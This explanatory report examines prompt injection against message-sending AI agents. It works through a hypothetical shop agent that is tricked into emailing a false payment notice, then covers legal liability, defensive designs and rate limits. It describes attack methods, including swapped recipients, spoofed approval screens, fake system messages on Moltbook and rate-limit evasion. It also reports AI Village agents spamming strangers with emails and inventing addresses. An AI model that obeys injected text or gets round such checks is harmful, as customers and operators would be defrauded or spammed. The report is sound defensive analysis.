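That computer did what its owner had set it up to do, so the example doesn't quite settle the furniture case. The customer could argue that the shop chose the tool and must accept the results, while the shop could argue that the notice was the stranger's act, carried out through the shop's tool. The Act allows either side to prove its point in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A valid signature would help the customer prove that the notice came from the shop's system. A log connecting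 the notice to the stranger's email would help the shop explain why its agent sent it, but would also be evidence that the agent did send it.

Even if a court attributes the notice to the shop, its effect under the Act depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law. The notice might count as an instruction on how to pay, so that the customer no longer owes anything, or as a mistake whose cost the parties must divide. The Act's rule on errors in automated transactions lets an individual avoid the effect of her own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it gives the shop no equivalent right when a stranger has misled its agent.

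#### Who "initiates" an email?

Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a US law on commercial email, responsibility for a message depends on who initiated it. A person initiates a message by originating it, transmitting it or procuring someone else to do so, and several people can initiate the same one. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", which means sending, relaying or storing a message through an automatic technical process when another person has identified the recipients or provided their addresses.

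This exemption protects an ordinary mail service, but it fits the shop's agent poorly. The agent chose the customer by looking through unpaid orders, then wrote a new message to her. The shop would have a better argument if the stranger had supplied her address, though the agent would still have written the text.

The chat transcripts described earlier are much closer to routine conveyance, because the stranger supplies both the text and the recipient's address. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces most of the Act, took a similar view of web forms for sending a page to a friend, as long as the company offered no reward for using them. But the FTC was considering people who wanted to share a company's advertisement, not strangers using the company's address for fraud.

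The stranger doesn't fit the Act neatly either. The Act defines procuring a message as paying or inducing "another person" to initiate it, and an agent isn't a person. But the stranger intentionally caused the shop's system to send the notice, so a court might instead find that the stranger originated it. The Act also treats an accurate sender address as misleading if someone gained access to it by false pretences in order to initiate the message. Tricking an agent into using the shop's address resembles this, but the stranger never had the account's password.

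In any case, the Act would do little for the customer. Its main requirements cover advertising. A notice about an existing order looks like a transactional message, which is mainly subject to the ban on misleading sender information. She couldn't sue under the Act herself, because only the government and internet access providers can. The Act would matter more if an attacker had used the agent to send advertisements to thousands of customers.

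#### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an airline that denied responsibility for what its chatbot said. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the same website said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

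Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

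The furniture customer could use much of this reasoning. She lost money because she relied on a false statement from the shop's own support service, as Moffatt had relied on the airline's. The tribunal didn't expect Moffatt to check one part of the airline's website against another, so the shop could hardly insist that the customer should have checked its email against its payment page.

But nobody had tricked Air Canada's chatbot. The claim required the tribunal to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The shop could argue that it did take care and that a criminal got past its precautions. That defence would be weak if the agent could put any account number in an email, but stronger if the attacker had to get around the shop's restrictions on payment details. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow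 it.

#### The closest cases involve hijacked inboxes

Courts have already divided losses from false payment instructions sent through real email accounts. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford*, a criminal broke into a car dealer's email and sent a buyer false bank details for 20 vehicles, and the buyer paid the criminal about $736,000. A lower court made the buyer pay again, but in 2018 a federal appeals court sent the case back to examine whether each side had taken ordinary care, so that the lower court could divide the loss according to fault.

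That approach would suit the furniture case better than asking only whose message it was, because a court could weigh the shop's decision to let an agent send unchecked payment details against the customer's decision to pay without phoning first. The shop may be in a worse position than the car dealer, because nobody broke into the shop's account. The shop gave the agent access and invited strangers to write to the agent.

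No reported decision appears to settle who bears such a loss when a stranger has tricked an agent, whether under the attribution rules in the UN model law and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the meaning of "initiate" in CAN-SPAM, or the law of negligent misrepresentation after *Moffatt*. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's browser doesn't settle the question either, because that case concerned who had accessed a website on a user's instructions.

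## Which designs keep strangers' text from steering what an agent sends?

An agent that sends a message decides whether to send it, who receives it and what it says. In the furniture case, the stranger's email influenced all three decisions. Developers have several ways to stop untrusted text from controlling some of these decisions without relying on the model to recognise an attack. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), states the aim as preventing untrusted content from authorising a consequential action by itself, even though such content can still influence the agent.

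### Removing the send tool

If the shop's agent can only save drafts, a stranger's email can still affect a draft's wording and proposed recipient, but an employee decides whether to send it. The drawback is that an employee has to handle every message.

The agent must also have no other way to send information. A draft-only agent that can open web addresses can still pass information to an attacker's server, and a calendar invitation reaches its recipient much as an email does. OpenAI warns that a command-line tool with unrestricted internet access can bypass higher-level controls. Atlas used a similar indirect route when it had Amazon's own assistant place an order. Removing the agent's sending tool also doesn't stop other software from sending chat transcripts.

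If an agent needs to send mail, a yes-or-no permission offers little protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system allows outgoing mail at all, an injected prompt can still get the agent to send a plausible email.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps developers decide what to remove. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

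- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted text, access sensitive data and send messages should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or run it where it has no sensitive data. They could also let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before the bot sends it.

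All of these stop the theft in Meta's example, but they do less to prevent relaying. A support agent has to read strangers' messages, so the shop can't remove A. Without B, the agent couldn't look up order numbers, which would make the false notice less convincing, but it could still send the stranger's words from the shop's address. If the mail account counts as a sensitive system, an agent that writes as the shop always has B. Limiting the agent to trusted recipients doesn't help, because the victim is a customer. Of Meta's options, only the human check on drafts addresses the false payment notice. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient against spam or agents' own mistakes.

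### Separating the part that reads from the part that sends

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and has the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by a label, such as "email summary 1", and ordinary software inserts the actual text when needed.

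A planted instruction can therefore no longer make the privileged model start a new task, but it can still affect the values that the quarantined model returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and an attacker who can write in them can get it to return a different one. The privileged model then carries out the correct plan with the wrong recipient. Google DeepMind researchers described this flaw in 2025, and in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted it as a gap in his design.

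The same gap affects a message's wording. If the plan is to email a customer a summary of her delivery notes, and the notes contain a false bank account, the quarantined model may copy the account into the summary. The privileged model never receives the summary, so it can't detect the false account.

Separation also makes an agent less flexible, because the privileged model has to plan without knowing what the documents say. Eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere later described several such designs. They say the designs work by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks", and they consider this a worthwhile trade-off (quoted in Willison (2025), *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

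### Recipient lists and fixed templates

A recipient list limits whom the agent can write to, but not what it writes. The strictest useful version for a support agent lets it reply only to the person who wrote in. The stranger could then influence only the reply to himself, which harms no customer as long as the shop has verified who sent the email. A list of all customers is much weaker because the agent could still send them the false payment notice.

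A fixed template limits what the message says. The shop could write its payment reminder in advance and leave gaps for the customer's name, the order number and the amount. Ordinary software would fill the gaps from the shop's records and take the bank account number from the shop's settings. A stranger's email might still trigger a reminder at the wrong time or influence which template the agent chooses, but it could not supply an account number.

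The gaps need limits too. If a gap for a customer's name accepts any text, an attacker could open an account under a "name" that contains a warning and a link, and the shop's software would put it into an otherwise genuine email. The software can restrict an order number to digits, but a gap labelled "additional information" has to accept free text, which brings back most of the original problem.

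Reviewing a template beforehand also doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep using it. The template is a firm limit only if the sending software rejects any message that doesn't follow it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that lets an agent send email. Its code sends whatever body the model supplies, and written instructions tell the model how to compose that body. One version of the instructions specifies a fixed template, while another tells the model to copy a password into the message. Both versions have the same code and interface, so a reviewer who examines only those can't tell the safe add-on from the harmful one.

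Templates work well for reminders, receipts and delivery updates, but poorly for unusual questions, which are a large part of the reason to use a language model for support.

### CaMeL, worked through on one email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, extends the two-model design by recording where each value came from. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), such tracking matters because harm can come from what influenced an action even when the content looks harmless. A correctly formatted email address doesn't show whether an attacker chose it.

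Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks an assistant to look up Bob's address in the latest email and remind him of the next day's meeting. Suppose an attacker sent that last email and hid an instruction in it to give the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends that address a message with the text "Remember our meeting tomorrow".
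2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and falls for the trick. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts nothing from it but an email address, so all it can do is return the wrong one.
4. The interpreter tags this address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. The attacker's address isn't on the user's list of known addresses, so the interpreter asks the user before sending anything.

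The attacker could not add another message or change the wording, because the program already contained the text and a single send command. He could change only the recipient, and the policy caught that. If he had supplied the address of another of the user's trusted contacts, the reminder would have gone to the wrong person, but its text would still have been harmless.

CaMeL's tags, called capabilities, describe a piece of data, including its sources and who may read it. They aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense, because they don't themselves give a program permission to do anything.

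The furniture shop's work is harder to protect this way. If the owner asks the agent to answer the latest support email, the privileged model can write a program that drafts an answer and sends it to whoever wrote in. The stranger's email can affect that answer, but the program has no step that sends a message to another customer. If she asks for payment reminders that mention any news from the delivery notes, text planted in the notes can reach a permitted recipient. A policy could block any message whose body depends on the notes, but it would also block the honest reminders. A better policy would require the account number to come from the shop's settings, which means the software has to handle the number separately from the rest of the text.

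If a user just tells the agent to deal with the inbox, CaMeL's privileged model can't write a complete program, because what needs doing depends on emails it isn't allowed to read. CaMeL therefore asks the user. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences. They also note that CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to stop attacks whose only result is text, such as a misleading summary.

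CaMeL's measured drawbacks are moderate. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. By contrast, the strict tracking that stopped every forged-sender attack on a GPT-5.2 agent more than halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes many tracking methods as too slow to be practical for agents that must respond quickly. People also have to write the policies and keep them up to date.

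An extension called CaMeLoT (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) can reject some plans before they run. It maps every path the program could take and checks the map against rules, such as one that a direct message must never go to an untrusted recipient. A plan like the one for Bob would fail this check before the agent had fetched any email, and the privileged model could then try to write a better plan. This avoids starting a task that the policy would later block. But the check considers only where the address will come from, so it would reject the plan even if the address turned out to be Bob's real one. Rules that depend on the actual address can be checked only once the program is running.

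### A fixed check outside the model

Many agents have no such interpreter, but their operators can still put a check between the model and its tools. When the model proposes a call, ordinary software compares it with a written policy before the call runs.

Common toolkits don't do this by default, as Mellafe Zuvic found in the audit for *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026). The audit covered LangChain (and its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. In a LangChain test with a simulated merchant, the model's call redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the call because it was correctly formatted. A similar test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the harmful call in advance, so these tests show what the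 software does with a bad call but not how often a model makes one.

Mellafe Zuvic then put a policy check called ScopeGate in front of the same tool. ScopeGate blocks a call unless the policy lists the tool, every restricted value is on an approved list, and any amount of money is a real number below a ceiling. Some actions also need an identifier that keeps the agent from accidentally repeating them. The attacker's account wasn't on the approved list, so ScopeGate blocked the call and the account didn't change.

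ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The prepared attempts had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because comparing it with the ceiling didn't produce a failure. An operator's own policy could easily contain similar mistakes.

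The policy must come from the operator, not the model's output, because an attacker who controls that output could otherwise change the rules. Even then, ScopeGate can only check values that have their own field. It could protect the account that receives the shop's payouts, but it couldn't check an account number in the body of an email, which is just part of the text. The shop would need an email template with a separate field for the account number so that ScopeGate could compare it with a list.

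#### Policies that change with the task

A fixed policy can be too rigid for an agent that does varied work. Progent, another policy check, uses a language model to write rules for each task and revise them as the agent works. Ordinary software enforces the rules. An attacker could then target the rule-writing model with text that causes it to widen the agent's permissions.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds its own tools on this approach, tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time, perhaps because making the planted request look harmless also made it less forceful. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

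The simulated Slack tasks come closest to relaying because they include posting messages. Progent reduced successful attacks in Slack from 58.3% to 10.8%, but completed tasks also fell, from 47.5% to 20.8%. Completion did not change in the banking tasks. The test used only eight user tasks per setting and one weak model, and a stronger agent's completion rate might fall much less.

PACE, a system by Li and colleagues, tracks untrusted and secret data. Just before a tool runs, it checks whether such data influenced the call and whether the user's original request covers the call's effects. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, while the agent's task completion rate fell by at most three percentage points. In a small test, none of 30 attacks that adapted to PACE succeeded. However, the version used in the experiments could restore some blocked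 calls, and the paper's proofs apply to a stricter version. The search for copied secrets also misses text that the model has paraphrased or translated.

#### When a trusted component signs the attacker's words

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested two outside checks together on agents that managed files, with an attacker trying to make the agents delete some. The first check requires a cryptographic signature on every record before the model may read it. The second requires a valid token, which the model can't create, before a tool may do anything destructive.

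With both checks on, no attack caused a deletion in any of the 12 combinations of four models and three attack routes, each with 150 trials. Legitimate deletions still worked at least 99.3% of the time. In the October 2026 revision, which withdraws several other claims from the August original, Leong stresses that the zeros follow from the design. A model can't follow instructions in a record it never receives, so the result doesn't measure how well the models resist attacks.

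The protection weakens when a legitimate component signs text that an attacker wrote. In the furniture shop, this could happen if the software that stores incoming mail signed every email it saved. The signature would correctly show which component saved the email, but the instruction inside would still be the stranger's. When Leong gave four models signed records like this, they tried to carry out the attacker's request in 62% to 100% of trials. The token check blocked two models' attempts. For the other two, the check didn't cover the requested action, which went through in 38% and 100% of trials.

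In a later test, the agent's software already held a valid token for one folder. All 83 attempts to delete something outside that folder failed. But when the attacker's text named a file inside the folder, the agent deleted the file in 31 of 42 trials. Leong didn't test email, but the shop's equivalent would be a token for writing to customers, which would block messages to anyone else but still allow the false payment notice.

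### Asking a person to approve

OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent contacts customers. A human reviewer may notice a wrong bank account even when no rule covers it, but only if the approval request describes the message accurately.

A description written by the agent isn't reliable evidence, because the attacker's text may have influenced it. Labels on a web page are also unreliable, because whoever made the page chose them. In an attack called "Lies-in-the-Loop", the attacker makes the approval request look harmless or pushes the dangerous part out of view.

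Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a confirmation screen from the action itself. In one of their examples, a user asks a browser agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft" that actually sends 5,000 to the attacker. An ordinary confirmation repeats the label and asks whether the assistant may save the draft. The card works differently:

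1. Just before the agent clicks, the browser's own code reads the form that the click would submit, including hidden fields. It notes the type of action, the destination website, the recipient, the amount and any attached file.
2. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction, and marks the action as risky if the user never mentioned them.
3. It displays the details in the browser's own window, where the web page can't change or cover them, with "Deny" as the default.
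4. If the user approves, it checks the outgoing request again and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed since.

The team tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with five open models. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no confirmation.

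In this test, a program played the user and refused every action that the card marked as risky. The 0% therefore shows that the card identified the attacks, but not whether real users would have refused them. The comparison with ordinary confirmations is more informative because it shows that an approval step achieves little when the attacker controls the description.

The card would also need changes before it could protect the shop's customers. It shows a message's recipient but not its body, so the false payment notice would look like an email to a genuine customer. And if the owner has only told the agent to deal with the inbox, without naming any customers, the card would probably mark every reply as risky.

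Even an accurate approval screen gives little protection if people approve by habit. If the owner is asked to approve 200 emails a day and one in 5,000 is fraudulent, she would see a fraudulent one about every 25 days, after approving thousands of honest ones. Willison worries that users will say yes to everything, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack in 2025 when he was jet-lagged. Meta also lists blind confirmation as a way its rule can fail.

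Irshad and colleagues try to reduce this fatigue by asking for only a single tap when the details match the user's instruction. But their agents still asked for 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task, and nobody has measured how real users respond to the card. The shop could instead ask for approval only when a message contains a link or payment details that didn't come from a template. Ordinary software would have to select those messages, because an attacker could influence a model's selection.

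### How the designs compare

The table shows how each design handles three attacks on the shop. In the first, a stranger gets the agent to write to someone it has no reason to contact. In the second, the agent writes to a customer it is allowed to contact, but the message contains the stranger's bank details. In the third, the stranger's words go out through a feature designed to repeat them, such as a chat transcript or a public answer.

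The shop would do best to combine several designs. Its agent could write freely only to the verified sender of an email. Payment notices would come from a template with a fixed account number, and an employee would approve anything else. Transcripts would go only to addresses that users had proved were theirs. A stranger could still trigger a badly timed reminder but could no longer put a bank account number in it.

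| Design | New recipient | Permitted recipient, attacker's text | Repeated content | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only, and a person sends them | Stopped if the person notices | Stopped if the person notices | Not stopped if other software sends it | A person handles every message; not measured |
| Rule of Two, limited to trusted recipients | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped for emails to other addresses, but not for public posts | Not measured |
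| Separate reading and sending models | Not stopped if the address comes from untrusted text | Not stopped if the reading model supplies the wording | Not stopped | No plans that depend on what the text says; not measured |
| Replies only to the verified sender | Stopped | Stopped for other customers | Stopped for emails to other people, but not for public posts | No messages to anyone else; not measured |
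| Fixed templates | Not stopped without a recipient list | Stopped, except in gaps that accept any text | Stopped, because the feature no longer works | No answers to unusual questions; not measured |
| CaMeL | Stopped, or the user decides | Stopped only if a policy restricts where the wording comes from | Not stopped if the user's task calls for it | 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84%; about 2.8 times the tokens |
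| Policy check on each call | Stopped if the policy lists recipients | Not stopped in free text | Not stopped in free text | ScopeGate: 0 of 10 legitimate calls refused. Progent: tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1% |
| Signed records and limited tokens | Probably stopped; tested only on file deletion | Probably not stopped if a trusted component signs the text | Probably not stopped | At least 99.3% of legitimate deletions worked |
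| Verifiable Action Card | Marked as risky, and the user decides | Not visible, because the card omits the body | Not visible, because the card omits the body | 78% of tasks completed, compared with 80%; 0.94 confirmations per task |

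## What can rate limits prevent?

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, agent or operator may take in a given time. It can keep the number of fraudulent messages small until somebody notices the fraud, but it can't stop an agent from sending the first one.

### How a token bucket works

A common design for rate limits is the token bucket, in which each token is a permit to send one message. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and the software adds new ones at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. Each message uses one token, and an agent with none left has to wait.

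An agent that starts with a full bucket has *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more in time *t*. It can therefore send at most

*b* + *rt*

messages in that time. Suppose the furniture shop sets *b* at 20 and *r* at 10 an hour, and an employee notices the false payment notices after six hours. The agent can have sent at most 20 + 10 × 6 = 80 of them. If the employee notices after three hours, the maximum is 50. Noticing within a minute still leaves about 20, because the agent can use up a full bucket in seconds.

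The shop should count recipients as well as messages. Gmail lets a company's user address one email to as many as 500 people outside the company, so four emails could reach 2,000 outsiders, the most Gmail allows one user in a day.

### Whose messages does the limit count?

One person running 88 agents, each with its own bucket, can send up to 88 × 80 = 7,040 messages in the same six hours. If all 88 agents share one bucket, the maximum is still 80.

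The figure of 88 comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz gained access to the site's database and found that about 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. The average doesn't show how many accounts were active or how much the number varied from person to person.

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) analysed 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first weeks and found two spam campaigns, both on 31 January 2026. Two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 posts. One published 4,999 in a single minute, so if Moltbook had a posting limit at the time, it wasn't working. The first campaign repeated a slogan. The second imitated hidden system messages to get other agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. 10a Labs didn't measure whether any agents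 obeyed.

With the shop's bucket, each account could have published at most 184 posts during the campaigns, which lasted about 16.5 hours. But the spammer could still have reached 7,179 posts by using 40 accounts, and the average owner had more than twice that many. A few days later, Moltbook introduced a CAPTCHA, which 10a Labs says a person or a language model can solve. The CAPTCHA slows posting but doesn't show which accounts belong to the same person.

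A limit per person also fails if an attacker can use other people's agents. Wiz found login tokens for about 1.5 million agents in the database, and anyone with a token could post as that agent. Moltbook has since fixed the flaw. An attacker with those tokens could have spread posts across agents belonging to thousands of people, keeping each person within their limit.

A limit on how many messages each recipient can receive helps when many agents write to one person at once, even if each agent stays within its own sending limit. A model provider could also cap how much its agents collectively post to any one website. Such a cap would have been useful at DseWiki, where OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts under thousands of invented names.

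### What Google and Microsoft allow

Both large providers of business email publish their limits, Google for Gmail and Microsoft in Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits*:

| Limit | Gmail for companies | Exchange Online |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per account | 2,000 a day | 30 a minute |
| Recipients per account | 10,000 a day, at most 3,000 of them external | 10,000 a day |
| Different recipients per account | 3,000 a day, at most 2,000 of them external | – |
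| Recipients per message | 2,000, at most 500 of them external | Up to 1,000 |

These limits are far too high to contain a fraud like the false payment notice. In the six hours before the employee notices, an agent could send 2,000 separate emails from a Gmail account, or 10,000 from an Exchange mailbox. Microsoft says it applies its limits to combat spam and mass-mailing worms.

Microsoft also caps the external recipients of a whole organisation. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025), an organisation with *L* paid email licences may send to

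500 × *L*^0.7 + 9,500

external recipients a day. That is 10,000 with one licence and 22,059 with a hundred. The cap counts every delivery, so 1,000 messages to one person count as 1,000 recipients.

An overall cap on an organisation's daily recipients works well against large numbers of agents. Microsoft lets an agent have its own mailbox, with a licence like an employee's. If a one-person shop added 88 such agents, the separate limits on its 89 mailboxes would total 890,000 recipients a day. The shop's overall cap would rise only from 10,000 to about 21,000, assuming that agents' licences count like any others.

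How a provider counts messages and recipients can matter as much as the limit it sets. When someone sends from a shared Exchange mailbox, Microsoft counts the message against that person's limit, not the mailbox's. Ten agents with access to the shop's support address could therefore each use a full allowance under the same name. Microsoft counts a mailing group in the company's address book as one recipient towards the mailbox limit, but counts every external member of the group towards the organisation's cap.

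Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) gives new organisations 10% of the normal quota for their first 30 days and 25% until day 60, and cuts trial organisations from 5,000 external recipients a day to 500. Microsoft also allows only 100 external messages a day from an organisation that uses the shared onmicrosoft.com domain instead of its own. These rules make newly created accounts less useful to spammers, but they do little against relaying, where the attacker uses an established company's account and its full quota.

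Neither company's general sending limits include a separate limit for agents. The closest equivalent is in Google's Workspace Studio, where employees build agents and other automated "flows". Google limits how many times a user's flows can run each day. It also allows each user 100 flows, and incoming mail can start up to 25 of them. These limits restrict how often the automation runs, but not how many people it writes to. When Google (2025) launched the service, it planned to allow email outside a company's main domain later, but only to domains on a list set by administrators.

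Microsoft similarly lets administrators restrict an agent's mail to and from outsiders, but this is not a rate limit. Microsoft's licences set no fixed maximum on how many agents one user can oversee, though general usage limits may apply. An operator who wants a shared limit for all of one employee's agents may therefore have to build it.

### Hundreds of thank-you emails

In December 2025, AI agents in a project called AI Village annoyed many people without any attacker's involvement. The project, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives agents their own computers and email accounts and sets them shared goals. On 22 December, the operators told ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could and to get confirmation that people appreciated them. Several agents began sending thank-you emails to strangers.

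AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, puts the total at "hundreds". It reports 24 emails from Claude Haiku on the first day and 31 on the second, and a running tally of 157 acts by Christmas Day. A language model wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, checked one email against the project's records. It was the 59th message in Claude Opus 4.5's sent folder, and it thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop."

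On 26 December, the operators told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They soon extended the ban to comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that they should probably have changed the instructions earlier.

A limit on volume would not have helped. Haiku's 31 emails in one day were under 2% of Gmail's daily limit, and the shop's bucket limit would have allowed them all in just over an hour. The emails were a nuisance because the recipients had never asked to hear from the agents.

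An agent with an unrestricted browser could sign up for webmail elsewhere even if its operators disabled its email account. Willison realised this after first thinking that the operators should have disabled the accounts instead of relying on instructions. An agent could get around any limit that counts only what passes through one account in the same way, so an operator also has to control which other services the agent can reach.

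### Limits that fit relaying better

AI Village's new rule amounts to a limit of zero on first-time recipients. A support agent can work under a similar rule, since it mostly answers people who wrote first. But that rule might not protect the victim in the furniture case, because she is an existing customer and the agent may well have written to her before. The shop would do better to limit how many conversations the agent starts, perhaps to three a day. The payment notice would count towards that limit because the customer hadn't written in.

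Another option is to limit near-identical text across accounts. This would have stopped the slogan on Moltbook after a few copies, and it would also work against the fraudsters who used hundreds of accounts to get Grok to repeat their links. It works less well when a language model rewrites each message, because no two messages need share a sentence. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp increase in promotional emails that an AI has apparently customised for each recipient and sent from the user's own account.

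The fraudster can reword each false payment notice, but every notice has to contain an account that the fraudster can collect from, and bank accounts are much harder to replace than wording. The shop's mail software could stop the agent after it sends the same unfamiliar account number to two customers.

Attackers can vary links more easily, so a limit should count all links to websites that aren't on the shop's list. A support agent probably needs to link only to the shop's own pages and a few delivery companies. This limit would miss a bank account or phone number in plain text, and it would miss a QR code unless the software decodes images.

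The shop could also suspend the agent automatically after a few complaints or bounces (messages that come back because the address doesn't exist). Bounces are a good sign that an agent is guessing addresses. Earlier in 2025, AI Village's agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks and invented most of the addresses. Suspending the agents after five bounces would probably have ended that early. But a notice to real customers doesn't bounce, and the customers may not complain until they have paid.

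Customers who complain will probably write to the support inbox, where the agent that sent the notice may answer them. Separate software therefore has to count complaints and be able to suspend the agent. It should count only complaints from people the agent has written to, or a stranger could shut down the shop's support by sending a few false complaints.

No published study appears to have tested these thresholds on agents. An operator would have to set them from its own records of normal mail, but an agent whose work changes every day may have no normal pattern.

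### How attackers stay under a limit

A fraudster may need only one message, such as the request to approve a $242,500 transfer in Zenity's tests, and any rate limit that lets an agent send email must allow at least one. A single public message can also reach a large audience, as Grok's replies under promoted posts did.

Attackers who need to send many messages can spread them across accounts. Among the malicious posts on Moltbook, 10a Labs found a group of about 112 with cryptocurrency scam links, from 112 different accounts. No per-account limit would detect one post per account. The posts may have come from unconnected people, but the effect on readers is the same. A site can respond by restricting new accounts. RubyGems suspended sign-ups altogether during the flood of packages, which also kept out honest newcomers.

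Even without coordinating, many senders who each stay within their limits can together flood one recipient. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published two unsolicited emails he had received that month. One sender described itself as an autonomous agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, though a person could have written that email. Exchange limits each mailbox to receiving 3,600 messages an hour, with at most about a third of that number from any one sender, but this only prevents the mailbox from being overwhelmed.

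Attackers can also get around rate limits by exploiting how software groups attempts. De Ceukelaire got three extra guesses at a security code by adding a comment to an email address, because the agent counted guesses separately for each spelling of the address.

Nothing obvious prevents an attacker from repeating this with a different comment in the email address each time. If a four-digit code stays valid, 1,667 spellings at three guesses each would give the attacker a 50% chance of finding it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that the trick fails if the service issues a new code for each attempt, or if different spellings don't lead to the same account. The remedy is to identify the account first, then count all guesses against it. A limit on how often an agent writes to one customer should also identify the customer first, or it will count two spellings of her address as two people.

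An attacker who can't fool the counter can switch channels. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe companies whose automated phone line verifies callers separately from the email agent. A caller can hang up and start again, and the two researchers took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. A limit on the shop's email agent wouldn't count messages posted on a marketplace unless both channels share one counter.

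Providers use more than fixed limits. A May 2025 answer on Microsoft's support forum said the company also monitors how often a mailbox sends and how varied its recipients are, and may act against a mailbox that is within its limits. A forum answer is weak evidence of how the system works. Such monitoring could catch an agent that suddenly writes to hundreds of strangers, but a single false notice to a customer would look normal.

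### What limits cost honest senders

Suppose the furniture shop has to warn 5,000 customers about a dangerous chair. If the rate limit lets the agent send 20 messages at once and then 10 more an hour, the warnings would take 498 hours, or almost three weeks.

Microsoft had planned to let each mailbox send to at most 2,000 external recipients a day, within the existing limit of 10,000. In January, it announced in *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) that it had dropped the plan indefinitely after customers said the new limit created significant operational problems. It kept the 10,000 limit and the cap on whole organisations.

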